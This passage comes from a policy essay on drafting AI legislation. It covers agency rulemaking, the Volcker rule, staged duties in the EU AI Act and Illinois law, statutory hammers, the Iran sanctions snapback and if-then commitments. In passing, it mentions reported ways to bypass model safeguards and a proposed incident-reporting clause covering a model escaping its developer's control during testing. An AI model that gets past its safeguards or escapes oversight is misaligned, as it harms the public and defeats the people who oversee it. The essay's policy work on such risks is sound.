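Companies can nearly always challenge in court the rules that apply to them, but a patient who fears an attack on the local hospital usually can't, because federal courts hear cases only from people with a concrete injury. So most of the legal pressure on the Office will come from companies that want weaker rules. The statute can also give hospitals and utilities a right to sue, though a court might still dismiss their cases.

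Put together, these choices give something like this:

> (a) The Office shall by regulation define "substantial help" and set tests for it. The definition must compare what a beginner can do with the model and what the same person can do with tools already on sale.
>
> (b) The tests may demand of a company only what the Office needs to measure that help. The Office may not block a model on any other ground.
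>
> (c) The Office shall publish the first tests within twelve months. Private laboratories may run them, but the Office decides.
>
> (d) Covered companies shall pay a yearly levy, sufficient to fund the testing and no more.
>
> (e) A covered company, or the operator of a service named in clause 1, may challenge the tests in court within ninety days. The tests apply in the meantime unless the court orders otherwise.

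The vague clause had 16 words and this one has well over a hundred, but a sponsor can leave most of them out of the speech. The Office still has a good deal of discretion. It could take "beginner" to mean a computer science student or someone who has never written a program, and that choice might decide whether a model passes. A legislature that cared about the difference would have to specify which it meant.

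### Too little rulemaking power

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a federal version, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In an essay on the Institute for Law & AI's website, Bullock compares how much the state laws and the federal proposal each leave to an agency.

Illinois requires developers to hire outside auditors, but its law does not explicitly let any agency make rules for those auditors. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and no official is responsible for defining them for AI. Because developers pay the auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

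California requires each developer to publish a framework describing how it deals with catastrophic risks. According to Bullock, Elon Musk's xAI complies with a short, vague document, and the law provides no realistic way to make it supply as much detail as its competitors do. New York gives its financial services department some rulemaking power, which could in theory fix this. Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies closely.

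The federal draft gives agencies much broader authority. CAISI would license auditors, revoke licences and write rules on conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department could set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of the documents that developers publish, which would allow an official to reject a thin framework.

However, broad rulemaking power does not make up for a duty missing from the statute. Under the draft, CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but it is unclear whether the developer would have to act on the auditor's findings. CAISI might try to fill this gap by regulation, but Bullock would prefer Congress to fill it because courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. The duty to fix a serious fault belongs in the core, and the agency can work out how to check that a company has done so.

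The comparison also suggests that a law that delegates little rulemaking power is sometimes the one that can pass. The three state laws that passed give agencies little or no such power, while the federal text was still a discussion draft when Bullock wrote. This is weak evidence against delegation, because passing any law is harder in Congress and much of the opposition concerned a different part of the draft, which would override state AI laws.

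Bullock is also unsure that the Commerce Department would use its new powers well. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, and Bullock sees no public sign that he has changed his mind. Bullock's answer is that the powers would at least be in law when the political will arrived. This is a fair argument for passing a framework early, since legal powers remain available after years without use. But using them also requires a team of testers, who will leave if nobody funds or consults them in the meantime.

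### Eighteen days without a framework

A different concern arose on June 12, 2026, when Lutnick signed a letter telling the AI company Anthropic that it needed an export licence before it could give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off the models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) relays Anthropic's explanation that officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered these weaknesses minor and common to other AI models.

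The government had no law designed for this. An executive order ten days earlier had called only for a voluntary scheme in which developers could let officials examine a model for up to 30 days before release, as Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes. To stop models already in use, officials turned to export controls.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the department's rules were a poor fit. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It also treated letting someone use a model as a "release" of the underlying technology. But users see only the model's answers, not its code or weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the department's own rules had treated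 cloud computing as a service outside export control.

The department could reply that a rival can partly copy a model by training another one on its answers. This reply is weakened by how the rules treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

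Commerce gave Anthropic no hearing and did not publish its reasons. The press obtained the letter four days later. One company sued on June 23, and four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Representative Trahan summed it up as "No law. No process. No oversight." Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce let some trusted partners use the models again, then withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days. Even Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, as long as a statute set out a fair process, according to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

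In the officials' defence, they acted fast, and if the flaw was as serious as they feared, 18 days without two models was a small loss by comparison. Bullock objects that the threat caught the government by surprise and left it improvising with powers meant for other things, but takes no position on whether the loss was justified.

The invented rule would not have covered this case. The Office tests models before release and can suspend one afterwards only if it has disabled a hospital or a power network, so it can't act when a model passes the tests and later turns out to have a flaw in its safeguards. The drafter needs to add a sentence, perhaps one letting the Office retest a released model on new evidence and suspend it for a fixed number of days during the retest.

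### How the Volcker rule grew

The Volcker rule, for which Congress gave agencies ample power, is usually cited as a warning against delegation. After the financial crisis, Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, wrote a three-page memo proposing a simple idea: banks that take government-backed deposits should not speculate on the markets with their own money, an activity called proprietary trading. Congress put the idea into the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010.

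The Volcker section of the act is 11 pages long, while the regulation and its commentary take up more than 900, according to Wall (2014) in *Notes from the Vault*. The regulators' 2011 proposal was 298 pages long and included more than 1,300 questions for the public, according to Fortune's *Bankers quit whining about the Volcker rule* (2011). The regulators received over 18,000 comments. The final version appeared in December 2013 with 2,826 footnotes, according to Landy, Hueckel and Kong (2015) in *Things the Media Believe the Volcker Rule Says... But It Actually Doesn't*.

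The Volcker rule itself has 71 pages, according to Harvard Law School's *Ruling Risk*, and the rest of the 900 pages are a preamble. Critics who compare the full 900 with Volcker's three pages therefore exaggerate the growth. Agencies write long preambles partly because courts can strike down a rule whose reasons are inadequate, so some of the length results from the judicial review that Congress insisted on in the bank rescue. The length is still a heavy burden on readers, and Robin Maxwell, who had practised bank regulation for 20 years, spent three days reading the document.

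Wall, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, traces the problem to the statute. Congress banned proprietary trading but allowed market making, in which a bank holds securities so that it can buy from and sell to its customers. The two can look the same. A bank might hold bonds because clients will want them next week, because it expects the price to rise, or both. Congress had set two conflicting aims and left five agencies to distinguish market making from proprietary trading.

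Wall thinks a short rule can work when it has one clear goal and compliance is easy to see. His example is a ban on banks buying manufacturing companies. The invented AI rule only partly meets those conditions. Anyone can see whether a company released a model before the Office had tested it, but "substantial help" is a matter of degree. If a lobbyist then added an exception for models with legitimate uses in cyber defence, the Office would have to separate attack from defence in a model that is good at both, a job much like the one Congress gave the bank regulators.

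Even a clear number would not have kept the bank rules short. Before 1981, US regulators judged case by case how much capital a bank needed to absorb losses. Capital at the largest banks fell, so regulators set a minimum. The formula treated safe assets such as government bonds as no safer than loans, so banks could meet the minimum by getting rid of the safe assets. Regulators made the formula more detailed, and banks found ways around that too. The first international agreement on bank capital, in 1988, took 30 pages of regulation, and the third took 616. Wall draws on the economist Edward Kane, who argued in 1977 that any rule that cuts into profits sets off this cycle. If Kane is right, an AI rule with real effects will get longer however well it is drafted, and it is better for an agency to add the pages than for a legislature to try every few years.

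### Who talks to the regulators

A more serious objection is that delegation only moves complexity to a place where industry has more influence. The Volcker rule provides unusually good evidence, because Krawiec's *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* examines who contacted the agencies before they had proposed anything. Members of the public sent thousands of letters to the council of regulators preparing a study of the rule, but 7,316 of the roughly 8,000 comments were copies of virtually the same form letter. Few of the individual letters from citizens showed much understanding of what proprietary trading was, whereas the banks sent long, carefully researched arguments. Financial firms, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for about 93% of the meetings and other contacts the agencies recorded.

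Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, describes the study as one of a growing number that find American rulemaking biased towards the companies it regulates. The Nation counted at least 111 meetings between regulators and Wall Street groups before the rule was final, and 18 with groups that wanted a strict rule.

Krawiec documents meetings but does not claim to measure their influence. Fortune described the proposal that followed them as "far more restrictive than previously expected". The Nation judged that the final rule would improve banking if regulators enforced it, and that the outnumbered reformers had made a real difference. The magazine sympathises with the reformers, who had an interest in claiming success, so its verdict deserves somewhat less weight. Complaints from the banks don't settle the matter either. Stewart, in *Why we need the Volcker rule*, observes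 that the banks spent millions lobbying to weaken the rule and then objected that it had become too complex.

Keeping the detail in Congress would not have kept the banks out either. They lobbied there as well, and Krawiec describes the concessions that the bill's supporters made to win votes. The press and the public followed the fight in Congress closely, but after the bill passed, few of them could follow an argument about the definition of market making. They would probably stop following an AI rule written after a disaster in the same way, and the companies would also know far more about their models than the Office did. The charge is therefore partly right, because industry can lobby both Congress and the agency but meets less opposition at the agency.

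The alternatives look worse, though. Illinois and California did not let their agencies set the detail and left much of it to the companies, which decide for themselves how thorough to be. In the Fable case, the company had no public rules to argue over and no chance to reply before the order took effect.

A drafter can reduce the imbalance with a few modest provisions. Krawiec could count the contacts only because the agencies chose to publish logs that the law did not require, so the statute could require such logs. If the Office had testers on its own staff, it could check what a company tells it about a model. And if the legislature decides whether security teams may use a model that fails the tests, lobbyists will have no reason to ask the Office for that exception.

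## Phasing in obligations by date, size and condition

An agency needs time to hire testers and write its rules, so a drafter has to decide what companies must do in the meantime. The invented rule phases in its obligations by date and company size. A duty can also take effect when a condition is met, such as the publication of a technical standard.

Any of these delays makes a law easier to pass, because legislators can vote for a duty well before anyone has to pay to comply with it. The delay also gives opponents time to get the duty changed after the public has stopped watching.

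### Three ways to delay a duty

A calendar date is the easiest trigger to explain. Companies can budget for it, and a legislator can tell a worried employer that nothing changes until next year. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, phases out ozone-depleting chemicals on a schedule of dates. But the drafter has to guess how long preparation will take. If the guess is too short, the duty begins before anyone can comply, and the agency has to choose between punishing companies unfairly and leaving the law unenforced.

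Phasing in obligations by company size reduces opposition, because legislators of every party sympathize with small companies, and a fixed cost such as an annual audit is a heavier burden for them than for large ones. It also gives the agency only a handful of companies to supervise at first, while it is still hiring. The FRONTIER Act, one of the US bills of July 2026, sorts developers into tiers. Revenue measures what a company can afford, but a start-up with almost no revenue could still publish a dangerous open-weight model. A drafter might therefore use size to delay expensive paperwork but not a ban on dangerous releases.

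If a duty begins only when the means of complying with it exist, the drafter doesn't have to guess a start date. This should reassure companies that fear a requirement nobody can explain to them. But somebody has to decide when the condition is met, and people who would gain from delay may influence that decision. Without a latest start date, the duty might never begin.

### Europe's timetable and its missing standards

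The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties took effect later, in stages. The European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), lists the stages. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed in August 2025, although their developers faced no fines for the first year.

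The largest group of duties concerns two kinds of high-risk system. Duties for systems with listed sensitive uses, including biometrics, education and employment, were due to apply from August 2026. Duties for systems that are safety components of products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, were due to apply from August 2027.

The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as good data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The technical detail is in harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. It may ignore the standard, but then it has to work out for itself how robust its system must be, for example, and convince a regulator.

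In May 2023, the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and that the rest were still unfinished.

The official texts record the delay but don't explain it. One probable cause is that the Commission made its request fourteen months before the Act's final text appeared, so the committees began work on requirements that legislators were still changing. The subject is also unusually hard, because engineers have much less experience testing whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly than testing whether a lift cable will hold.

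Governments were also late in setting up the national authorities needed to enforce many of the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which eventually postponed the high-risk duties, cites these delays along with the missing standards.

### A conditional start becomes a fixed one

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments dated November 19, originally proposed postponing the high-risk rules until the Commission formally confirmed that companies had adequate support. The rules for listed uses would have started six months after that decision, and the rules for products twelve months after. If no decision came in time, both sets would have started on dates fixed in the law.

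Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, removed the condition and kept the latest dates:

| Duty | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, listed uses | August 2, 2026 | Six months after the Commission's decision, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, and by August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
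| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | February 2, 2027 | December 2, 2026 |
| New bans on AI-made sexual images of people without their consent and on AI-made child abuse material | None | None | December 2, 2026 |

According to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), both institutions worried that companies would not know when the rules took effect. The worry was reasonable because the Commission's proposal allowed standards, specifications or its own guidelines to count as support. The Commission could therefore have brought the rules into effect on the basis of guidelines alone, and companies could then have disputed whether those guidelines were adequate. Companies also supply many of the experts who write technical standards, so a start date that depended on the standards would have given them some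 control over their own deadline, though the latest permitted start dates limited how much they could gain.

Fixing the dates probably didn't delay the duties much. The duties for the listed uses could have started earlier only if the Commission had made its decision before June 2027, which looked doubtful with only one standard finished by October 2026. But the fixed dates don't allow for a further delay in the standards. If the standards aren't ready in December 2027, either the duties begin without them or the law has to be amended again.

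Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the change came out on July 24, 2026, only nine days before the original August deadline. Companies had spent eight months unsure whether to prepare for that date. Those that had paid to be ready on time ended up no better off than those that had counted on a postponement, and both will remember this when the next deadline approaches.

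### Rescue or retreat?

The circumstances that summer make a strong case for the postponement. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that in July the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft. A company selling software to schools could not be sure whether the rules applied to it, had no standard to follow and might have had no national authority to ask. Starting on time would have meant much guesswork, with different answers in different countries.

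Compliance would still have been possible, though. Outside certifiers were scarce, but among the listed uses only biometric systems can need one. The duties for general-purpose models also began on schedule in August 2025 without harmonised standards, which the Commission had not even requested. It relied instead on a code of practice, which gives weaker legal protection but sets out what the regulator expects of developers. This was easier because it involved far fewer companies and one central regulator, the EU's AI Office. Still, it suggests that a stopgap could have covered at least some of the high-risk duties.

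The delay also allows more systems to be exempt. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly, and selling one unit in time is enough to exempt later units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Any other product launched in the extra sixteen months can stay exempt until its design changes significantly. Software that its maker rebuilds every year will lose the exemption fairly soon, but a scoring tool that an employer installs and leaves unchanged may keep it for a decade.

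Reopening the law to change the dates let legislators change other things too. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, reports that the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, which will get equivalent rules under a separate machinery law. Parliament and the Council also added the bans on sexual images, so not all the changes favoured industry.

The Commission treated all this as technical. It estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million, but it prepared no impact assessment because, it said, there were no policy options to compare. Starting the duties on time with a stopgap was an option, and an assessment could have compared the savings with the harm that the rules might have prevented during the sixteen-month delay.

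Members of the European Parliament backed the delay with fixed dates by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its later notice, *AI Act*, records that the final text passed by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, connects the changes to a growing debate over how to balance safety against innovation and competitiveness. The politics had shifted since 2024, and the duties that had not yet begun were the easiest to delay.

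By August 2026 the postponement was probably justified, but mainly because public bodies had not done their part in the preceding two years. It also left the underlying difficulty unresolved. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments merely bought time. Even if the Act does not demand too much, postponement carries a risk, because legislators can agree on a later date more easily than on a better rule, and the same complaints can return as the new date approaches.

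As of December 2026, the new date for the listed uses is a year away. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidance on how the Act fits with product-safety laws, and until September 2027 to publish a template companies can use to plan how they monitor their systems. The template is due three months before the first high-risk duties begin. If the template or the standards are late, there will be a reasonable case for postponing the duties again.

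### Do duties survive better once they have begun?

The European record offers some support for starting early. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) stresses that the amendments neither suspended nor deferred the duties that already applied, including the bans and the rules for general-purpose models. Undoing those duties would have meant taking away a protection people already had, which is harder to defend than allowing a few more months of preparation.

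The protection is only partial. Since February 2025 the Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. The Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage training. The final text weakened the duty less than that. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's learning, but they no longer have to guarantee a result. The early duties may also have survived partly because they were easy to meet, since a ban on a few practices costs most companies nothing.

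The AI Act was not written in a crisis, so we can't tell from it how phasing would work in a law that depended on one. Phasing is probably riskier in such a law. If the law is passed after a hospital attack, for example, public support may peak on the day of the vote, while companies will still be paying attention two years later.

### Illinois: audits adopted in 2026 and owed in 2028

The Illinois law on frontier AI, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, stages duties by both date and size. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with disclosure and whistleblower duties, and that requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits begin on January 1, 2028. The later duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes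 Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that a developer that first passes that threshold after the start date gets 90 days before the audit duty applies. Without this grace period, a growing company could break the law as soon as its revenue passed the threshold.

The delay was part of the bargaining. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, says that legislators moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 during passage. Other amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the AI company Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency about who could audit and what an audit should cover. The report doesn't show that the later date won any votes, but the change fits the usual pattern, in which delay is one of the easier concessions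 for a sponsor to make.

There are also practical reasons for the wait. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to spend it building compliance programmes and combining them with those for California and New York. Auditors need time to learn a job that hardly exists yet. The delay for safety frameworks is harder to defend, because large developers already publish them under Californian law.

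The audits face two threats before 2028. The first is that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and the federal draft from Obernolte and Trahan would override them. The second resembles the threat in Europe. Bullock pointed out that no official is responsible for defining the standards that Illinois auditors must follow. If nobody has written credible standards by late 2027, developers can ask for more time with the same argument that worked in Brussels. Illinois could reduce this risk now by asking a named body to draft the standards and publishing that body's progress.

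### What should bind on the first day

A useful way to sort duties is to ask whether a late start would do damage that nobody could repair afterwards. By this test, a few inexpensive duties should begin at once:

- **Registration.** The agency can't supervise companies it doesn't know about. A form with a contact name and a list of models takes days to complete.
- **Incident reporting.** A company needs no technical standard to report that its model has broken into a hospital. Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier. The reports will also give the state a year of evidence about real failures before the first audits.
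- **Record-keeping.** Nobody can recreate a test log that a company never made. Investigators of the next accident will want to know what the developer had seen beforehand.
- **Preservation of evidence.** Companies routinely delete old logs, and after a disaster some may have reasons to hurry. The amended AI Act lets the AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain the data and documents it needs to check compliance. Logs can contain private conversations, so a drafter should limit the order to a particular incident or inquiry.
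- **Protection for whistleblowers.** Employees may know about a danger months before the agency has any testers, and the protection requires little preparation from an honest employer.

Other duties can wait. Audits need trained auditors with an agreed method, and without them an early audit might give a company nothing more than a certificate. Release tests need an agency that can run them. Design changes to products already on sale can take longer, because a hurried redesign may introduce new faults. Small companies can have extra time for paperwork, but not for reporting incidents, because the harm to victims of an attack doesn't depend on the developer's size.

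Fines can start later than the duty they enforce, as they did for general-purpose models in Europe. Companies then have time to practise complying with a rule that is already law, and opponents have to argue for repeal to stop it. This works best for duties that companies can at least attempt, such as keeping records. If a ban on releasing dangerous models carried no penalty for a year, it would encourage companies to release them during that time, so the agency needs the power to order a withdrawal from the start.

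Applied to the invented rule, this gives:

> (a) From the day this Act takes effect, a covered company shall register its models with the Office. It shall report within 72 hours any attack in which a model played a part, and any escape of a model from the company's control, including during testing. (b) It shall keep its safety test results for five years, and all records of a reported incident until the Office releases them. (c) The ban in clause 3 begins after twelve months, or after twenty-four months for companies with yearly revenue below $500 million. For the first six months of the ban, the Office may order a company to withdraw a model but may not fine the company.

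The words "including during testing" cover an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, which clause 3 misses. The extra year for smaller companies in (c) remains a weak point, because the rule covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that builds one has substantial resources, whatever its revenue. A drafter who doesn't need those companies' support should give them the same twelve months as everyone else.

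The regulator also needs deadlines, early enough that companies have time to prepare once its tests exist. The AI Act's governance chapter applied a year before the high-risk rules were due, but national authorities were still late, and the companies' deadline was postponed. An early deadline for the regulator does little good unless missing it has some consequence.

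## Triggers that act without a new decision

American agencies usually face no penalty for missing a deadline set by Congress. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester 2024) reports that they missed more than 1,400 such deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half of the total. The REAL ID Act of 2005 required federal agencies to stop accepting identity cards that fell below a security standard, but they only began refusing them in May 2025, 17 years after the first deadline.

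A statutory hammer attaches a consequence to lateness. It is one of four kinds of default trigger:

| What sets it off | Example | Who finds that it has happened | What follows | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event | In the invented rule, a model disables a hospital | The Office | The Office may suspend the model | The suspension ends after thirty days |
| A measurement that crosses a threshold | A developer's tests show that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon | Usually the developer | The developer adds safeguards or holds the model back | The developer finishes the safeguards, or rewrites its policy |
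| A missed deadline | An agency has no rule ready for a type of toxic waste | Anyone with a calendar | Burying that waste becomes illegal | The agency issues the rule |
| Notice that a deal has failed | European governments accuse Iran of breaking the nuclear agreement | The governments that give notice | Old UN sanctions return after 30 days | The Security Council votes to keep them lifted |

Sunset clauses also work by the calendar, as do treaty amendments that bind every member that fails to object in time.

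### Imposing a measure or opening a power

The waste ban and the Iran sanctions were meant to take effect automatically. The invented rule's emergency clause leaves the decision to the Office, which "may" suspend a model but doesn't have to.

An official with a power may never use it, because she fears a lawsuit, lacks staff, or works for a minister who dislikes the law. Bullock worried about this with the Commerce Department. A trigger that imposes a measure automatically removes the problem, but it also acts on false reports, and it can impose only what the legislature thought of in advance. Suppose the model the hackers used also reads scans in two hundred other hospitals. An automatic shutdown would then hurt patients that an official with discretion could have spared.

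Automatic measures therefore suit conditions that nobody can seriously dispute, and a missed deadline is the best example. They are poorly suited to AI incidents, since investigators may need weeks to learn whether a model disabled the hospital or merely wrote some of the hackers' emails. The definition of an incident in the Kill Switch Act, one of the US bills of July 2026, raises the same difficulty.

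A drafter can still make small duties take effect automatically after an event and leave the large ones to an official. The European code of practice for general-purpose models works roughly this way. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code also provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The deadlines start without anyone having to make a decision, and a needless report does little harm.

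### Two American hammers

Congress passed its main hazardous waste law in 1976, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not issue the core rules until May 1980, according to *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*. When Congress revised the law in 1984, it set EPA at least 44 deadlines, according to a count cited in Mastrodimos (2023). It backed some of them with "hammers", default rules that would take effect automatically if EPA missed the deadline.

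The best-known hammers concerned burying waste in the ground. EPA had to decide how companies must treat each listed waste before disposal, working in batches with deadlines from 24 to 66 months away. If it had no rule for a waste by the last deadline, nobody could put that waste in a landfill. Two of the earlier batches had a softer hammer. Companies could still put those wastes in landfills, but only in well-built ones, and only after certifying that they had looked for a practical way to treat the waste and found none.

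The hammers mostly worked. EPA missed the deadline for some wastes in the earlier batches, so the softer hammer took effect for those, but it signed the rule for the final batch on May 8, 1990, the day the 66 months ran out. The design gave chemical companies a reason to want the rule, because without one they would have had nowhere to send their waste. The quality of the rules was more mixed. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out parts of the last rule that let companies dilute some wastes when the statute required real treatment. Haste may have contributed, though courts also strike down rules that agencies took a decade to write.

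Congress tried a different design for food labels. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, signed on November 8, 1990, required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to publish proposed rules and then issue final ones by November 8, 1992. If the FDA missed the final deadline, the proposed rules would become final. The FDA said in a notice on the rules that this provision, known as a hammer, was meant to push the agency and everyone else involved to settle the issues quickly.

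The FDA missed the deadline, so its proposals became law. But under the timetable in a separate FDA notice, companies did not have to comply with them for another six months. The agency published its final rules in January 1993, so no company ever had to print a label based on the proposals. The overhaul covered nearly every food label in the country and was two months late, which is a good result compared with REAL ID.

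Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that the hammer pushed officials to settle the main questions and considerably strengthened the FDA's bargaining position against both food companies and other parts of the executive branch. Anyone who stalled would get the FDA's own draft. For an agency that wanted strict labels, this hammer was therefore closer to a benefit, although lawyers describe hammers as penalties on the agency.

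The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* reports that an ordinary deadline makes an agency act only a few months faster on average, and that hammers appear to do better. But one case study of hammers found that the agency neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time for some scientific questions. The Congressional Research Service adds that these distortions are more likely when the deadline is tight and the agency gets no extra resources. A new AI office created in a crisis would probably face both conditions. Wu (2025) objects that the debate concentrates on punishing late agencies and overlooks rewards for punctual ones.

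These two cases suggest checking any hammer by asking who would like its default. The hammer in the invented rule, which bans releases without the minister's written consent, does badly on this check. A minister who favours the industry could sign a consent for every company, and the Office would never need to write a test. An Office that distrusts the industry could delay the test on purpose, because the default is stricter than any test it could justify in court.

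The food-label design avoids most of this:

> The Office shall publish draft tests within six months. If it has not adopted final tests within twelve months, the drafts apply until it does.

Companies that want better tests now have a reason to help finish them, and the Office gains nothing by stalling except its own draft. The remaining risk is that the Office publishes no draft, and the bill can keep the ban with ministerial consent for that case alone.

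### The Iran snapback

Suspending a measure is an easy concession in a negotiation, but restoring it may take a second political fight, which the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to avoid. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Ordinarily the Council would have needed a new resolution to restore them, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

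The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal had the UN Security Council vote on continuing sanctions relief, rather than on reimposing sanctions. Sedehi (2026) describes this procedure, known as the snapback, in *UN Sanctions on Iran*. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another was failing significantly to perform its obligations. If the Council did not pass a resolution continuing the relief within 30 days, the old sanctions returned. A veto therefore could not keep sanctions off, and once a participant had given notice, any one of the five permanent members could bring them back by vetoing the resolution.

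France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on August 28, 2025. On September 19 a resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed without a veto because it won only four of the nine votes it needed, according to *UN Security Council Nixes Resolution to Halt Reimposition of Sanctions Against Iran* (2025) from FDD, a Washington institute that campaigns for pressure on Iran. A Russian and Chinese attempt to delay the sanctions' return failed a week later, and the UN Secretariat treats them as back in force since September 27.

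Russia, China and Iran maintain that nothing came back. In their view the resolution behind the deal expired on October 18, 2025, and the sanctions ended for good. They give three reasons why the European notice was void:

- **Skipped steps.** The deal has its own dispute procedure, which runs through a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board and takes about 50 days. The three governments had not completed it.
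- **Bad faith.** Iran had signed a new agreement with nuclear inspectors on September 9, and the Europeans went ahead anyway.
- **Unclean hands.** The Europeans had failed to deliver the trade and finance they promised Iran, so they could not invoke a deal they were breaking themselves.

The first argument is the strongest. The paragraph of the resolution that creates the snapback mentions only the notice and the 30 days, which favours the Europeans. But the deal is an annex to the same resolution, so a lawyer can read the two together. The Europeans had used this argument themselves, when they told Iran that it could not cut its commitments before exhausting the dispute procedure. In their defence, they started the procedure in 2020, but the joint commission never met. The third argument is weaker, because the International Court of Justice has generally been wary of it.

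An earlier dispute had already shown that the snapback could be contested. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to use the snapback in 2020. Thirteen Council members replied that its notice was invalid, according to a letter from Iran's foreign minister reported by Iran International. The text did not make clear whether a country that had left the deal still counted as a participant.

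The dispute weakens enforcement because sanctions need continual administration. A committee of all the Council's members lists the sanctioned people and companies and looks into violations. It works by consensus, so Russia or China can block any decision, including on the agenda. Reviving the panel of experts that used to gather evidence would take a new resolution, which either country could veto. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records that in June 2026 the Council had to vote, 11 to 2 with two abstentions, just to hold a meeting on the subject. Some governments still enforce the sanctions themselves, but nobody effectively polices the others.

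So the reverse vote avoided a veto on the decision, but the work of carrying it out could still be vetoed. An AI agreement with a snapback should state whether notice alone triggers it or other steps must come first, and whether a country that has left the agreement can still give notice. It should also name an official whose record settles whether the measure has returned, and let the enforcement body act by majority vote. The great powers may refuse majority voting. Without it, the snapback would still give willing governments a legal basis to act, but drafters shouldn't present it as automatic enforcement.

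The design is safer within one country because a court can settle whether the notice was valid. For instance, a legislature could let the minister exempt a company from testing, but provide that the duty to test returns thirty days after the Office objects unless the legislature votes to keep the exemption.

### If-then commitments

Threshold triggers came into AI policy mainly through the companies. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in 2023. In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist turned AI policy researcher, called them if-then commitments. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must make sure that users can't easily get that help from it. People who disagree about whether such a model will arrive soon, or ever, can still agree on what should happen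 if it does. A sceptic gives up very little by signing, because he doesn't expect the condition to be met.

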